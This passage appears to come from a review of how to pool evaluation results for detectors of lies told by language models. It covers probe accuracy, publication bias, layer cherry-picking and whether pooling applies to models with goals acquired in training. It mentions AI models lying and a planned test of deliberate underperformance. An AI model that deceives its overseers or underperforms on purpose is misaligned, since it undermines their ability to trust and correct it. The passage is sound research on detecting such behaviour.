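Grouping similar models can give a narrower, more useful prediction interval. For the 11 models that score at least 40 on the capability index, the linear probe's prediction interval is 0.78 to 0.99. A developer whose model also scores at least 40 can use this range, provided the lies are prompted and resemble those in the study.

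When reviewers don't group results by type of model, the overall average can be a poor estimate for every type. The judge, for example, averages 0.89 over all 32 models, but 0.94 on the 28 that write out their reasoning and 0.56 on the four that don't.

The contest's baseline judge is a similar case. Its AUROC averages 0.758, but it scored 0.96 on one validation set and 0.56 on the other. None of its six results is between 0.62 and 0.94, and treating them as one group gives a prediction interval from 0.14 to 1.38, which is wider than AUROC's range of 0 to 1.

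### Unpublished failures and chosen layers

Pooling can't correct for results that nobody published. Suppose a type of probe has an average balanced accuracy of 0.65 across many settings, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and researchers publish only the results above average. The published results will average 0.73 with a standard deviation of 0.06, so a prediction interval calculated from them will be too high and too narrow.

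Nobody knows how many detector results are missing in this way, but researchers try far more detectors than they write about, as EleutherAI did with its roughly 290 modules. Results for whole kinds of lie can also be missing. Kumar planned a test on deliberate underperformance but left it out because the models rarely followed the instruction to underperform. Kumar reports the omission, so reviewers know about it.

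Medical reviewers look for missing studies with a funnel plot, which shows each study's result against its precision. If small studies with poor results are missing, the plot is lopsided. Funnel plots work badly for AI detectors because results differ so much for real reasons, and the small studies may have tested other kinds of lie. Researchers can guard against missing results better by registering their plans before testing or by reporting their failures in an appendix. Cooney and colleagues report in an appendix that a version of the unrelated-questions method that reads activations lowered the median balanced accuracy from 0.81 to 0.76. A contest can also help if the organisers publish every entry's final score, since all the entries face the same hidden test sets.

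Researchers can also publish selectively within a study by reporting each probe only at its best layer. *Beyond Liars' Bench* tests a logistic regression probe at two depths, and its average over the four test sets is 0.49 at the shallower depth and 0.46 at the deeper one. Picking the better depth for each test set raises the average to 0.55, which makes a probe that is slightly worse than chance look slightly better than chance. Many studies search dozens of layers rather than two. Reviewers should use results for a layer chosen on separate data. If a paper reports only the layer that did best on the test set, they should mark it as having a high risk of bias and check whether excluding it changes the pooled result.

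### Whether to pool at all

The best argument against pooling is that the average has no practical use. An auditor wants to know how well one detector will work on one model's lies, and a probe that scores 0.84 on one kind of lie and 0.13 on another has no meaningful overall accuracy. The random-effects model also assumes that the next case comes from the same population as the past ones. The published tests cover mostly open models and lies that researchers produced on purpose. A more capable model with a goal it acquired during ordinary training may be outside that population, and no interval from these studies would then apply to it. If the detectors are available, running them on new answers gives better evidence than any pooling formula.

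Readers who don't pool studies formally still have to combine results informally. They may remember the highest score or count the papers that report success, but both methods ignore the size of the studies and the differences between them. Pooling within a condition also shows things that single results can't. Results from 31 models showed that detection of prompted lies improves with capability, and the prediction intervals showed that the linear probe's failure on trained lies is too large to be ordinary variation between models.

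Pooling is worthwhile when the studies test the same kind of detector on the same kind of lie, and there are enough of them to estimate how much the results vary. Ten independent studies would be a reasonable minimum for the full bivariate model. Linear probes tested on prompted lies come closest to having enough results, but most of those results come from a single paper. Too few studies of trained lies have verified what the model believes for their results to be pooled, so reviewers would do better to list each result with its subject model, kind of lie and threshold. Reviewers comparing prompted and trained lies should also list them in separate rows, without a combined estimate.
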